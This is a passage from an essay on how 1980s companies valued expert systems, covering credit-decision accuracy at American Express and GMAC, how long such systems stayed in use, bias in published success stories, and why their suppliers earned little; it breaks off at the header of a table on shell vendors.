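Value per case = labour saved + (increase in the share of right decisions × average cost of a wrong decision)

By Kingston's figures, the share of right decisions in the American Express accuracy test rose from 85 to 96.5 per cent, which means 11.5 fewer errors per 100 cases. Better decisions are therefore worth more than the labour saving when an average error costs more than about 8.7 times (1 ÷ 0.115) the value of the labour saved per case.

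None of the accounts gives the minutes saved per case, so the following calculation is only an illustration. An authorizer who costs $30,000 a year and works 1,670 hours costs about 30 cents a minute. If the program saves three minutes a case, it saves 90 cents of labour. Better decisions are worth more than that if an average error costs over $7.83. At $50 an error, they would be worth $5.75 a case, more than six times the labour saving. Dr. Dobb's described the system as doing the work of 700 authorizers, but on these assumptions that labour saving would be the smaller part of its value.

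But the average error may have cost much less than $50, because the average has to include every decision the testers marked as wrong, even harmless ones. Suppose company policy was to refuse a certain kind of $200 purchase, and an authorizer approved one. If 19 out of 20 such customers pay anyway, the expected loss is only $10.

An expert system can also add labour. Bank of America's program for checking letters of credit took longer than a clerk did. If it added ten minutes, worth $5, to each letter and caught one extra error in every 200 letters, it would save money if each of those errors cost more than $1,000. A bank that counted only the time would reject the program no matter how much the errors cost.

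### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A single average cost works only if the program reduces every kind of error in the same proportion. Credit decisions go wrong in two directions, at very different prices, so a lender needs a longer formula:

Value per case = labour saved + (fall in the share of wrong approvals × cost of a wrong approval) + (fall in the share of wrong refusals × cost of a wrong refusal)

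When a card company wrongly approves a charge, it loses the unpaid bill and the expense of trying to collect it, minus any amount recovered. When it wrongly refuses one, it loses at least the fee it would have earned from the shop. The table uses assumed costs of $500 for a wrong approval and $20 for a wrong refusal. The accuracy figures come from the American Express test, but the split between the two kinds of error is invented.

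| For 1,000 purchases | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizers | 30 | 120 | 85% | $17,400 |
| Program that mostly errs by refusing | 5 | 30 | 96.5% | $3,100 |
| Program that errs only by approving | 35 | 0 | 96.5% | $17,500 |

The two programs are equally accurate, but one saves $14.30 a purchase before labour and the other loses ten cents. Which one is better also depends on what each kind of error costs. If refused customers often cancelled their cards, so that a wrong refusal cost $600, the program whose only errors are wrong approvals would be cheaper. Even a flawless accuracy test would therefore not have shown what Authorizer's Assistant was worth, and neither Kingston nor the Butler Cox Foundation says which kind of error it reduced.

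A lender can always make fewer wrong approvals by accepting more wrong refusals, or the reverse. If it refuses everyone, for example, it makes no wrong approvals. To reduce both errors, it needs better information or a better way of using what it has. In a current American Express service, shops send extra data with each authorization request. The service's web page, *Enhanced Authorization*, lists fewer false refusals and less fraud as separate benefits.

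In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), Einav, Jenkins and Levin studied a large car-finance company that adopted credit scoring, a statistical method of predicting from past loans how likely an applicant is to repay. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 a loan. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safer ones contributed similar amounts to the gain, so a company that looked only at its bad debts would have missed about half the benefit.

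### Novices at General Motors Acceptance Corporation

General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the car maker's finance company, had both problems among its own staff. It lent money to about 12,000 American dealerships to keep cars in stock, and each dealer had to repay promptly as it sold the cars. A credit analyst reviewed every dealership at least once a year, recommended how much to lend, and suggested ways to reduce the risk.

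By the late 1980s, retirements and promotions had left GMAC with less experienced analysts. They learned the procedures quickly but often overlooked signs that a dealership was in trouble. Hutson's *ANALYST* (1989) explains that some novices were too lenient because they feared losing dealers to less demanding lenders. Others were so strict that they drove high-performing dealerships to competitors.

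These mistakes do not cancel out, even if the average loan is about right. Suppose a dealership borrows $2 million and GMAC earns 1.5 per cent on it after costs, or $30,000 a year. If a failing dealer has sold cars without repaying the loans on them, GMAC might lose $400,000, about a year's profit from 13 good dealerships. But a good dealer who leaves may stay away for five years, which would cost GMAC $150,000 in profit. One failure would then cost less than losing three good dealers.

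GMAC's expert system, ANALYST, first checked a dealer's financial statement for missing or inconsistent figures, since these statements often contained errors and a few were deliberately misleading. If the figures suggested trouble, the program prompted the analyst with more detailed questions. It then applied rules to identify risks and recommend remedies. For example, a stock of used cars that would take 73 days to sell counted as an overstock, which meant that too much money was tied up in used cars, and the general remedy was to sell them off. After further questions, the program might recommend selling only the cars held for more than 30 days.

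GMAC expected a payoff of at least $2 million a year. It hoped to halve the time for a review, spend less effort on internal audits, cancel a planned training course, and lose less money when dealers defaulted. Hutson says the size of the last benefit was uncertain, because it depended on the economy as well as the program, but that it could push the payoff above $2 million. The list omits keeping the good dealerships that a strict novice would have driven away, though this was one of the problems GMAC had set out to solve.

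All 230 American branches had the system by December 1988. When Hutson wrote, analysts had used it for 12,000 reviews, and most users reported measurable time savings. Hutson gives no results for defaults and says the full financial effect would take several more months to appear.

### Why avoided losses were harder to count

GMAC knew how long a review took as soon as the analyst finished it. Avoided losses are harder to measure because a company can't observe a default that never happened. It has to estimate them by comparing the cases that went through the program with similar cases that did not.

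Sassone (1988) wrote in *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems* that it was generally agreed that firms should compare results with and without a system, not before and after it. If GMAC's losses had fallen in 1989, a stronger car market might have been the reason. Sassone also warned that forecasts of relative gains cannot be disproved. If a supplier promises 10 per cent more revenue, any result can later be called 10 per cent higher than it would have been without the system.

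The value-per-case formula is a simple form of what Sassone called decision analysis, which values a system by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. Sassone thought the method suited routine choices such as a loan officer's, and that a company could check the forecast by tracking how often decisions succeeded. Firms seldom used it because they rarely knew the probabilities and few systems supported repeated decisions with known payoffs. Sassone added that most expert systems were still research projects, which did not need a cost justification. As a result, many firms probably had no record of their old error rates when they later wanted one.

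A change in losses also takes many more cases to detect than a change in handling time. Suppose a lender's bad-debt rate falls by a tenth, from 2 per cent of loans to 1.8 per cent. The lender would need about 73,000 loans assessed with the system, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If handling time falls by a tenth and has a standard deviation of half its average, about 400 cases in each group are enough. GMAC did nearly 20,000 reviews a year, so it could have measured the time saved within weeks but might have waited years for a reliable figure on defaults.

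The benefit of better decisions also takes longer to measure than the time saved. A card company does not know that a purchase was a bad risk until the customer fails to pay the next bill, and it may then spend months trying to collect the money. Meanwhile, the manager who approved the system has to report some benefit, and can already point to the time saved.

Published accounts of expert systems reflect the difference between saving time and making better decisions. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. The survey lists accurate and consistent decisions as "non-quantifiable benefits", along with customer satisfaction. But a lender can quantify accuracy if it is willing to run a comparison.

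In 1989 GE Capital compared the decisions of its collections managers with those of a program called PAYMENT. The program was a statistical model, not an expert system, but the same test would have worked for either. According to the American Economic Association's *The quiet revolution in debt collection* (2017), the company split overdue credit-card accounts between the managers and the program. Each chose whether an account would get a recorded message, a call from a collector or no action. After a few months PAYMENT had recovered 7 per cent more debt than the managers. Its advantage was about 9 per cent when the money it saved by leaving more customers alone was included.

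The experiment came close to measuring the two gains separately. The 7 per cent came from better choices about whom to contact, and the rest from doing less work. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of accounts were alike, but the Association does not say how GE Capital divided them. Makuch, Dodge and colleagues (1992), who built PAYMENT, reported in *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy* that the system reduced annual losses by about $37 million. There was room for such a gain, because in 1990 the company spent $150 million on collections and recovered only about 60 per cent of overdue balances.

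### What becomes of a saved hour

Time savings were easy to count but, as with Northrop's planners, they produced a financial gain only if the company changed its staffing or had other useful work for the spare hours. In Sassone's example of the common calculation, a system that saves 10 per cent of the time of 100 workers, who each cost $50,000 a year, is valued at $500,000.

Sassone pointed out that the calculation gives the same result whether workers spend the saved time at the water cooler or on their most important tasks. He thought the method tended to undervalue office systems, because an employee can be worth more to a company than the salary it pays. That reasoning is plausible for a salesperson who uses a free hour to see another customer, but less convincing for a clerk who has no more forms to process.

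ANALYST shows how a large time saving can be hard to turn into money. GMAC estimated that the system would save its 400 credit analysts 55,000 hours a year, the working time of about 33 people. If these hours accounted for the whole $2 million minimum payoff, each would be worth about $36, a believable cost for an analyst's time. But the analysts worked in 230 branches, so the average branch would save 239 hours, or about a seventh of one person's year, which is too little to cut a job. GMAC could benefit by having branches take on more business without hiring, or by having analysts spend the time on more difficult reviews, which Hutson lists as an intangible benefit. In the second case, the gain would come from better decisions, and GMAC would have to measure it by the change in its losses.

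The saving was also small as a share of each analyst's job. A review took between six and seven hours, so 20,000 reviews took about 130,000 hours, or 325 hours per analyst, which is roughly a fifth of a working year. ANALYST was expected to cut that time by a little over 40 per cent, saving about 8 per cent of the analyst's working year.

The general rule is the one that computer designers call Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share s of a job and a program makes it k times faster, then:

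New output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If a tenth of the job becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of its original time, and output rises by about 10 per cent. If the program did that tenth instantly, output would rise by only 11 per cent. Making the program even faster therefore adds almost nothing, and the firm would do better to improve the other nine-tenths of the job.

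The same rule fits Credit Assistant's 20 per cent productivity gain at American Express, which means each case took about 17 per cent less time. If all of that saving came from nearly eliminating mainframe requests, the requests had taken up only about 17 per cent of the job.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, thinks the expert-system boom ended partly because the tasks the systems handled were a small part of their users' work. Solving medical diagnosis, for example, did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of what they do. This argument holds for productivity but not for the quality of decisions. A doctor may spend five minutes on a diagnosis that determines months of treatment. Similarly, a GMAC analyst spent a fifth of the year on reviews that influenced how much money the company lent. A firm that chose projects by the hours each task took would overlook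 quick tasks in which mistakes are expensive.

### AT&T Capital's separate figures

AT&T Capital, a leasing and finance company with over $12 billion in assets, reported both kinds of gain together. In 1992 it began to automate its "small-ticket" business, which handled small leases and loans. It built one set of systems to decide on new applications, another to manage customers' credit lines, and a third to collect late payments. *Automating Credit and Collections Decisions at AT&T Capital Corporation* (1997) reports that 73 per cent of credit-granting decisions were by then automatic.

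The company credited higher productivity with cutting operating costs by more than $3.1 million a year. It credited better decisions with cutting bad debts by $1.1 million a year and increasing business volume by $86 million a year. These systems date from the 1990s and may have relied more on statistics than on experts' rules, but few companies published such a breakdown for an expert system in the 1980s.

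The $86 million is by far the largest figure, but it measures volume rather than profit. Suppose a leasing company buys a photocopier for $10,000 and leases it to a customer who pays $11,800 over the life of the lease. The company pays $1,000 in interest and $300 for administration, and sets aside $200 to cover customers who stop paying. The lease adds $10,000 to the company's volume, of which it keeps $300, or 3 per cent, as profit.

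At that margin, $86 million of new business would bring in about $2.6 million. With the $1.1 million saved on bad debts, better decisions would be worth $3.7 million, slightly more than the saving in operating costs. At a margin of 1 per cent they would be worth just under $2 million, and the two gains would be equal at about 2.3 per cent. AT&T Capital does not report the profit on the new business, so we cannot tell which gain was larger. Adding the three amounts together to get $90 million would greatly overstate the benefit, because it would count all the new business as profit.

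The two gains are also harder to separate than they seem. The systems gave customers faster answers, and a business that wants a photocopier may sign with whichever lender replies first. Some of the extra volume may therefore have come from speed, although the company credited it to better decisions. Similarly, XCON's claimed savings are easiest to believe if much of the money came from faster delivery, which has value even when no employee works fewer hours.

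The $1.1 million fall in bad debts is more impressive if it is a fall in the total. A lender that takes on more business normally has more customers who fail to pay, so a lower total would mean the systems chose much better customers or collected much more from those who fell behind. If the $1.1 million is instead the difference from what the company would have lost at its old rate, actual bad debts could have stayed level or risen.

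### When everyone follows the same rule

Hutson listed a standard review process among ANALYST's intangible benefits, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues valued Credit Assistant partly because it enforced credit policy consistently. Whether this consistency makes money depends on what makes a decision right.

Sometimes a decision is correct because it follows the rule. If a state forbids a method of collecting debts, an analyst who uses it is wrong by definition, and a program that always applies the law correctly prevents that error. Whether a loan is good, however, depends on what the borrower later does, so a lending policy can produce bad decisions in every branch even when it is applied correctly.

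A mistaken rule may still improve decisions. Suppose the right credit line for a certain kind of dealership is $1 million, and half the analysts set $800,000 while the other half set $1.2 million. A program that always sets $1.1 million is off by $100,000 every time, which is half the analysts' error. A program that always sets $1.4 million is just as consistent, but its error is twice the analysts'. A company therefore cannot tell from consistency alone whether its program is more accurate than its analysts.

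Shared errors also add up. Across 230 such dealerships, the analysts' mistakes would roughly cancel out, and GMAC would lend about $230 million, the right amount. It would lend $253 million with the $1.1 million rule and $322 million with the $1.4 million rule. In a recession the company would then be overcommitted everywhere, whereas a lenient novice could do serious damage in only one branch.

However, a shared error is easier to correct. GMAC would have to find and retrain each lenient analyst, but it could fix a lenient rule once and send the new version to every branch. Consistency also makes the error harder to notice. If two analysts disagree about a dealership, their manager knows that at least one of them is wrong, but if every branch gives the same answer, the company has to discover the mistake from its losses, which are hard to measure.

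Modern lending data show that a uniform formula can make systematic errors. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender. They found that loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, even though lending algorithms of this kind leave out race and gender.

To find out whether more consistent decisions are worth money, a company has to measure something other than agreement with its own rules. The car-finance study, published as *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, measured profit. It found that differences in profitability between dealerships narrowed after the company introduced scoring, and suggests that scores may have made up for the uneven quality of what local staff knew about borrowers. The differences could also have narrowed because the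 best dealerships got worse, but average profit per loan rose by about $1,000 at the same time, so the greater uniformity did not come merely from losing good local judgement.

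## How many systems stayed in use, and why others were dropped

In 1987 most companies that had tried expert systems had not yet put one into daily use. In the Butler Cox Foundation's survey of its members, 75 per cent were working on expert systems but only 13 per cent had one in operation. The foundation compared these results with surveys by Pactel in Britain and JIPDEC, a computing organisation, in Japan.

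| Survey | Companies | In operation | Trial or development | Considering | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Cox Foundation, early 1987 | 104 | 13% | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Pactel, March 1987 | 257 | 13% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| JIPDEC, April 1986 | 203 | 5% | 20% | 45% | 30% |

Pactel's sample included more small companies, and only 38 per cent were active, about half the share among Foundation members. But the same share of each group had a working system, so the members' extra experiments had not yet given more of them one. Nine per cent of members thought the technology would be crucial to their business within three years, compared with 24 per cent of Pactel's companies.

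Suppliers also reported that few applications were in operation. The Foundation wrote to 80 suppliers in Europe, and the 20 that replied gave the stage of 2,036 applications. Of these, 234 (11.5 per cent) were in operation. A few years earlier, Johnson's *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology* had listed more than 180 experimental projects in Britain and the United States, but perhaps only 20 systems in routine use. Almost all of the systems in routine use were small and had generally taken six person-months or less to build.

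Most projects in a fast-growing field are new, so these figures do not mean that nearly nine in ten failed. Suppose firms start three times as many projects each year as the year before, each project takes two years, and none fails. For every 100 projects started in the latest year, 33 are in their second year and 17 are finished, so only 11 per cent of all projects are in operation. If each project takes one year, the share rises to a third. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins put typical effort at three person-months to two person-years, so many teams could have finished within a year. Recent starts probably explain much of the gap between projects started and systems in operation, and stalled trials some of the rest.

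Some trials stalled because companies had not worked out the cost of full use, as the Foundation's abandoned pilots showed. Others stalled for technical reasons. Some experimental systems were too large to turn into working ones on a microcomputer, and most products could not use a company's existing data. A few packages may never have been used. The suppliers counted more than 6,000 customers but only 4,400 applications, although the Foundation thought this was mainly because customers did not tell suppliers about everything they built.

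For their British survey, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins chose ten users and five consultancies or software houses because they were likely to have interesting experience, so an ordinary British company probably had fewer working applications than those surveyed. They left out the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk. A few teams had 8 to 12 working applications. A slightly larger group had two to five, mostly built by tiny teams that had begun with modest goals. Firms that started with a large project seemed more likely to fail, mainly because of how people reacted to the system rather than faults in the program.

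### Five years after the catalogue

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed a group of systems over time, which the 1987 surveys could not do. Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications dating from the early and mid-1980s, located an important subset through a telephone survey, and collected detailed information on each system. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

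If the systems disappeared at a steady rate, about a fifth of those remaining disappeared each year, and half were gone after a little over three years. Many had been running since before 1987, so their full working lives were longer.

Gill worked from a catalogue compiled before anyone knew which systems would last. This is a much better basis for a survival rate than a collection of success stories, but the systems a telephone survey misses can still bias the result. Some abandoned systems may have had no developers left to answer questions, while some firms may have refused to discuss systems they valued. Suppose a catalogue lists 100 systems and a survey traces 70, of which 23 are still in use. The true survival rate is 23 per cent if none of the 30 missing systems is in use, and 53 per cent if all of them are.

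A comparison with the replacement rate for ordinary business software of the same age would also help. Companies replace conventional programs too, so the loss of two-thirds of the expert systems in five years doesn't show how much worse they did than other software.

A system can be profitable even if it lasts only a few years. Holden planned for a help desk to last only three years. A system that costs $100,000 to build and brings in $80,000 a year after upkeep has made a net $140,000 by the end of its third year. A system that stays in use for ten years may earn less if it has few users.

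Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic objectives. The more important reasons for dropping systems were that users did not accept them, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

This conclusion calls for caution because the catalogue included only programs that looked like commercial applications by 1987. Many technical failures had already dropped out as prototypes or pilots, so Gill's finding is weak evidence of why those trials stalled. The evidence also came from people at the companies, sometimes years after the event, and developers may find it easier to blame a manager's change of mind than to admit that the rules gave poor answers.

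### Four ways to lose a working system

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, described eight expert systems that the research centre of the Finnish electronics company Nokia began between 1986 and 1990, with some detail on how individual systems ended. They had worked on the systems themselves and chose the most influential and widely used, so their sample does not show how often such projects succeeded.

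| System | Task | Lifetime | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | From 1986 | An independent company developed and sold it |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | From 1987 | Its screen interface survived in another product |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | From 1987 | Moved to an independent company in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | 1989–1996 | Never went beyond limited, mainly experimental use |
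| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | 1990–1997 | Ended as the exchange business declined |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | 1988–1992 | In production use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Managing technical documents | From 1990 | Still supplied with Nokia's equipment in 2002 |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | From 1986 | Went into production use at OKO bank |

CabCon is a clear exception to Gill's pattern. Customers needed so many kinds of cable that CabCon's rules could not produce suitable designs for all of them. Engineers had to correct the results by hand, which was awkward because the program had no graphical interface. Nokia kept it in trial use for seven years without solving either problem.

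Users could also neglect a program that gave good answers. At Broken Hill's sinter plants, which prepare ore for smelting, an expert system showed operators only the data that mattered at the time. According to the Butler Cox Foundation, the operators thought vital information was missing, although it was all there. The company redesigned the display to look like the strip charts the operators already knew. If it had kept the original screen, they might have gone back to the charts.

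An expert system also changes its user's job. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, studied systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that the way a system changed people's tasks was related to whether they still used it years later. The results agreed with research on job design, which suggests that people are more willing to use a system that gives them more control or makes their work less routine. Users may therefore abandon even an accurate system if it makes the interesting judgements and leaves them to type in the facts.

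People could ignore a separate program more easily than one built into their normal work. In the Foundation's supplier survey, 42 per cent of applications were not connected to a company's main computer systems. American Express built Authorizer's Assistant into its handling of referred purchases, which probably helped the system stay in use.

Losing a developer was most dangerous when one person had built the whole system. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company Du Pont, most of them very small and developed by a single person. Suppose a replacement costs $100,000 a year and needs six months to understand the rules well enough to change them. The company then spends $50,000 before the first improvement. A system that earns $60,000 a year recovers that in ten months, but one that earns $15,000 takes more than three years. The company might sensibly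 drop the less profitable system even though it still works.

Handing a system over for maintenance caused trouble because the people who had built it were often not the ones who would look after it. A research team could adjust rules informally, while an ordinary computing department needed documents, tests and a fixed budget. Digital took about a year to take over XCON from Carnegie-Mellon. The Foundation also warned that experts who had helped build a system might be reluctant to keep correcting it.

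At Nokia, RFT used rules from experienced engineers to help design radio circuits. The developers found a prototype relatively easy to build, but updating and maintaining the design rules became a problem. MATIAS, which is probably the Finnish farm-lending system that d'Agapeyeff praised, had a few thousand rules and was also hard to check and maintain. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had thought expert systems were far less burdensome to maintain than large COBOL programs. But they were judging mostly simple systems that had not been in use for long, so the companies may not yet have reached the years when maintenance becomes expensive.

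Some firms dropped working systems because their priorities changed. Nokia used DXCON to configure several hundred telephone exchanges. The system was slow, with some operations taking about half an hour, but Nokia stopped using it because fixed exchanges had become less important to its business.

Internal politics, like a change in the market, could lead a firm to drop a system. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that senior managers gave little direction and that a project could depend too heavily on one departmental manager. If that manager moved on, the successor might see the system only as a maintenance expense.

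### Economic causes under another name

A company deciding whether to keep a system should ignore what it spent on building it, because it cannot get that money back. What matters is the value of continuing:

Yearly value of keeping a system = (share of suitable cases in which staff use it × yearly benefit at full use) − upkeep

Suppose a system would bring in $100,000 a year if staff used it for every suitable case, and upkeep costs $40,000 a year. It makes a net $50,000 a year if they use it for 90 per cent of those cases, but loses $10,000 if they use it for 30 per cent, even if its answers are as good as they were on the first day. A manager who shut it down could truthfully tell a researcher either that users did not accept it or that it no longer paid for itself.

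Many of Gill's managerial causes were economic in the sense that they changed a system's costs or benefits. Departing developers and difficult handovers raise the cost of upkeep, and a change in products lowers the benefit, so a system can meet its original financial target and later stop being worth its cost.

But some decisions to drop a system were bad for the company as a whole. If a sales department gains $100,000 a year from a system that the computing department pays $40,000 a year to maintain, a computing manager told to cut spending has a reason to drop it, even though the company would lose $60,000 a year. The uncounted hours at Digital's French repair centre were a mild form of this problem. Better accounting could have saved a system dropped for this reason, but a system that staff avoided could be saved only by making them want to use it.

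To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know each system's yearly benefit and upkeep cost when the company abandoned it. Without those figures, Gill's study is good evidence that many abandoned systems had worked, but weaker evidence that abandoning them was a mistake. A case study by Millett and Powell emphasises financial causes more. According to a summary by Nurminen and colleagues, the main factors behind failure at one unnamed company included financial constraints, too few resources for maintenance, and poor project control.

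### What successful projects had in common

Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, used information from 69 project managers at IBM to study which conditions made success more likely, measuring success by user satisfaction. Users were more satisfied when projects had good developers and a good shell, when the users' characteristics favoured the system, and when users took more part in development.

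This fits Gill's finding that acceptance mattered, but satisfaction is not a financial result. Staff may like a program that saves them an unpleasant task even if it brings the company nothing, and they may dislike one that catches their expensive mistakes. It is also uncertain whether taking part made users more satisfied, because people who already liked a system may have been more willing to take part. If the managers rated their users' satisfaction themselves, the ratings may also be biased, because the managers were judging their own projects.

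*Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* has a similar difficulty because it draws on a survey of 74 knowledge engineers, who rated the issues behind successful implementation and reported the benefits. They knew how hard it had been to collect the rules, but the people paying for the system were better placed to judge whether it had been worth it.

The study of 130 systems at Du Pont supported seven of nine suspected causes of success, including the importance of the problem and the quality of the developers. It found no support for the other two, the difficulty of the problem and backing from managers. Nurminen and colleagues thought the similar results at IBM and Du Pont made the conclusions more likely to hold elsewhere. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because Guimaraes and Yoon worked on both studies and probably brought the same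 questions to each.

Duchessi and O'Keefe (1995), by contrast, found that management support mattered. They compared three successes and three failures at three companies, mainly in engineering. Other factors that mattered were an urgent problem, visible business benefits, the amount of organisational change, and whether users had a personal stake in the system.

The size of the systems may explain the disagreement, since management support could be essential for large systems but make little difference to small ones. One employee at Du Pont could build a small program without a large budget or changes to anyone else's job. A system that alters how several departments work needs a manager who can settle disputes and keep funding it.

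Six cases are also too few to separate causes from coincidences. A factor that has a 50 per cent chance of being present in each case has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all three successes and none of the failures. A researcher who examines 20 such independent factors has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Some of the factors also tend to occur together, since an urgent problem attracts management support, so it is hard to tell which of them made a project succeed.

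### Why success stories cannot give a success rate

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 working systems by searching publications. This number shows that expert systems had spread well beyond a few famous cases, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many systems companies had built. Counting published failures would not help much, because firms and developers have little reason to write about them.

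Suppose companies build 1,000 systems and 300 last. If developers publish accounts of 40 per cent of the lasting systems and 2 per cent of the others, readers will find 120 successes and 14 failures. The published success rate will be about 90 per cent, three times the real rate of 30 per cent.

The timing of the papers also makes it hard to tell how many systems stayed in use. Almost all of them, 97 per cent, had appeared since 1986, and Nurminen and colleagues observe that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems only recently put into use. A system described in its first year counts as operational even if the company drops it in the third. The trade press was no more systematic. Cutter Information Corp. relied on suppliers and selected users for its yearly market review, which it admitted was "less than scientific".

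*The Rise of the Expert Company*, a 1988 book by Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, made the strongest public case for large returns. It describes more than twenty companies, many of which reported at least a tenfold increase in productivity on some task. It also includes a catalogue of expert systems by Paul Harmon. Gill may have used that catalogue for the 1995 study, since the dates fit. If so, the study directly tested how well the book's examples lasted.

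In the book, a Du Pont executive said that the company's 70 expert systems in routine use had returned an average of seven times their cost. A typical system took one person-month to build and saved $100,000 a year. The book also credited Du Pont with more than 200 systems and a return of about $10 million over four years.

If Du Pont had built 200 systems by the time it had 70 in routine use, the sevenfold return may exclude the cost of the other 130. If all 200 cost the same and only the 70 brought in money, the return on the whole programme would have been about 2.5 times the investment, which is still very good but about a third of the figure in the book.

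Du Pont could afford a high failure rate because each attempt was cheap. At $100,000 a person-year, an attempt that takes one person-month costs about $8,300, so a single system that saves $100,000 in its first year pays for 12 attempts. A company that spends $1 million on one system has no other systems to offset a failure. The proportion of systems abandoned is therefore a poor measure of a programme's return unless it is weighted by cost.

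Reviewers disagreed about how much the stories proved. The Los Angeles Times thought the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some large American corporations worked. *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, an academic journal, published four reviews. The first, *The rise of the expert company (1)* (Cuff, 1989), welcomed the concrete financial examples but warned that the book favoured success stories and that the tasks were narrow. Some of the stories, especially in the book's second half, ended in anticlimax.

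The next reviewer was much harsher, complaining that for every expert system that dealt with a real problem, many others were demonstrators at best, and that the book did not explain the difference. The book also left open whether each program had captured knowledge that already existed, and whether a conventional program could easily have done the same job. This is a serious objection to the savings figures, because if ordinary software could have produced most of the gain, expert-system technology deserves credit only for the rest.

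The fourth review, *The rise of the expert company (4)*, accepted the case studies as proof of the book's argument and recommended it to every corporate executive in America. Its one complaint was that the book treated resistance from data-processing departments as an unsolved problem. The reviewer argued that those departments could become allies if developers offered them expert-system tools for their own work. This advice was also relevant to how long systems lasted, because the same departments would often have to maintain them.

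Five years later, in *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) described systems that sped up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred and often reduced errors to zero. He wrote that such successes had been repeated a thousandfold around the world, yet most companies had adopted the technology slowly and cautiously, and he did not know why. One possibility was a flaw in the technology that the best examples did not reveal. Gill's results suggest that such a flaw might appear as systems aged and lost staff or their original developers, since the best examples were usually new, well staffed and maintained by the people who had built them.

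### Systems that firms kept quiet about

Supporters such as Richard Barfus of MindBox also explained the missing successes by saying that companies hid their best systems from competitors. Better evidence for this comes from sources with less commercial interest in the technology. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that companies became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage. Because companies could talk more freely about their simplest applications, the survey probably made British business look less advanced than it was. *Advanced Information Systems* also gives up on an accurate count, partly because many industrial systems were "highly proprietary".

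Some of this secrecy lasted for decades. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. One of them, Denny Brown, who had worked for the software supplier Teknowledge, mentioned a system for a consumer-goods company that its makers were still not supposed to discuss.

The published lists are incomplete because companies kept some systems secret, but that isn't evidence that those systems did well. Companies also keep quiet about failures, and there were probably more failures than successes to hide. The secret systems would raise the overall survival rate much only if there were many of them and they lasted unusually long. If there were as many of them as in Gill's sample and two-thirds survived, the combined survival rate would rise from a third to a half.

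Sometimes even a company's own developers never learned what their system was worth. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Peter Hart described a later program that helped low-paid telephone staff at the office-equipment maker Ricoh diagnose faults in copiers. It used probabilities instead of hand-written rules, took one or two people a year or two to build, and stayed in use at the company's Chicago help desk for ten years. Each fault solved by telephone could avoid a technician's visit, but Ricoh never told anyone how much the program had saved.

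Other systems seemed to disappear because they became part of larger products. Reid Smith, who had managed research centres at Schlumberger, told the same meeting that the company had used its Dipmeter Advisor commercially from about 1983. The program interpreted the tilt of rock layers around an oil well, and for a time Schlumberger charged 50 cents a foot for it, or $2,000 for a 4,000-foot well. The company later built related techniques into its general oilfield software, so a survey of which systems still existed could have counted Dipmeter Advisor as abandoned.

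The expert's rules may not have been the part that lasted. Nokia's engineers kept RFT's screen interface but discarded its automatic design, and users of Nokia Planner preferred to move tasks around on the screen themselves rather than rely on its automatic scheduling. Smith, who wrote the graphics for Dipmeter Advisor, thought they might have had a bigger effect than anything else in the system.

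## Why suppliers failed while some users profited

A supplier can earn a tiny part of what an expert system is worth to its user. Brian McCune, a founder of the software company Advanced Decision Systems, told the Computer History Museum meeting about a signal-analysis program he had built for the American military for $1 million. Five years later a senior official thanked him for saving $500 million. McCune could not describe the program, so nobody can check the figure. Even if it was 50 times too high, the client saved ten times what it had paid.

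American Express and its software supplier, Inference, show the same contrast. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) reports that the productivity savings from Authorizer's Assistant alone gave American Express an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 per cent. That is the yearly discount rate at which the project's net present value would be zero. If the savings were level and continued for many years, the project paid for itself in between 18 months and just over two years. Phillips gives no breakdown of the figure. At Inference, only the consulting unit made a profit from 1988 to 1990, while American Express was extending the system across the country.

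A supplier cannot charge much more than the customer's next best option would cost, whether that is a rival's product or the customer's own programmers. Suppose an expert system brings a company $500,000 a year for five years. The company pays $60,000 for a shell and $100,000 for a Lisp machine, both realistic prices for the mid-1980s. It also spends $500,000 on gathering the knowledge and writing the rules, and $100,000 a year on upkeep. Over the five years it gains $2.5 million and spends $1.16 million, for a net gain of $1.34 million. The shell's supplier receives $60,000, or 2.4 per cent of the $2.5 million.

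### Four companies and their shells

Four American companies led the market for large shells. Feigenbaum helped found two of them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and McDermott helped found Carnegie Group. The table combines figures from Phillips with what former staff recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting.

| Company | Main shells | Revenue | What happened |
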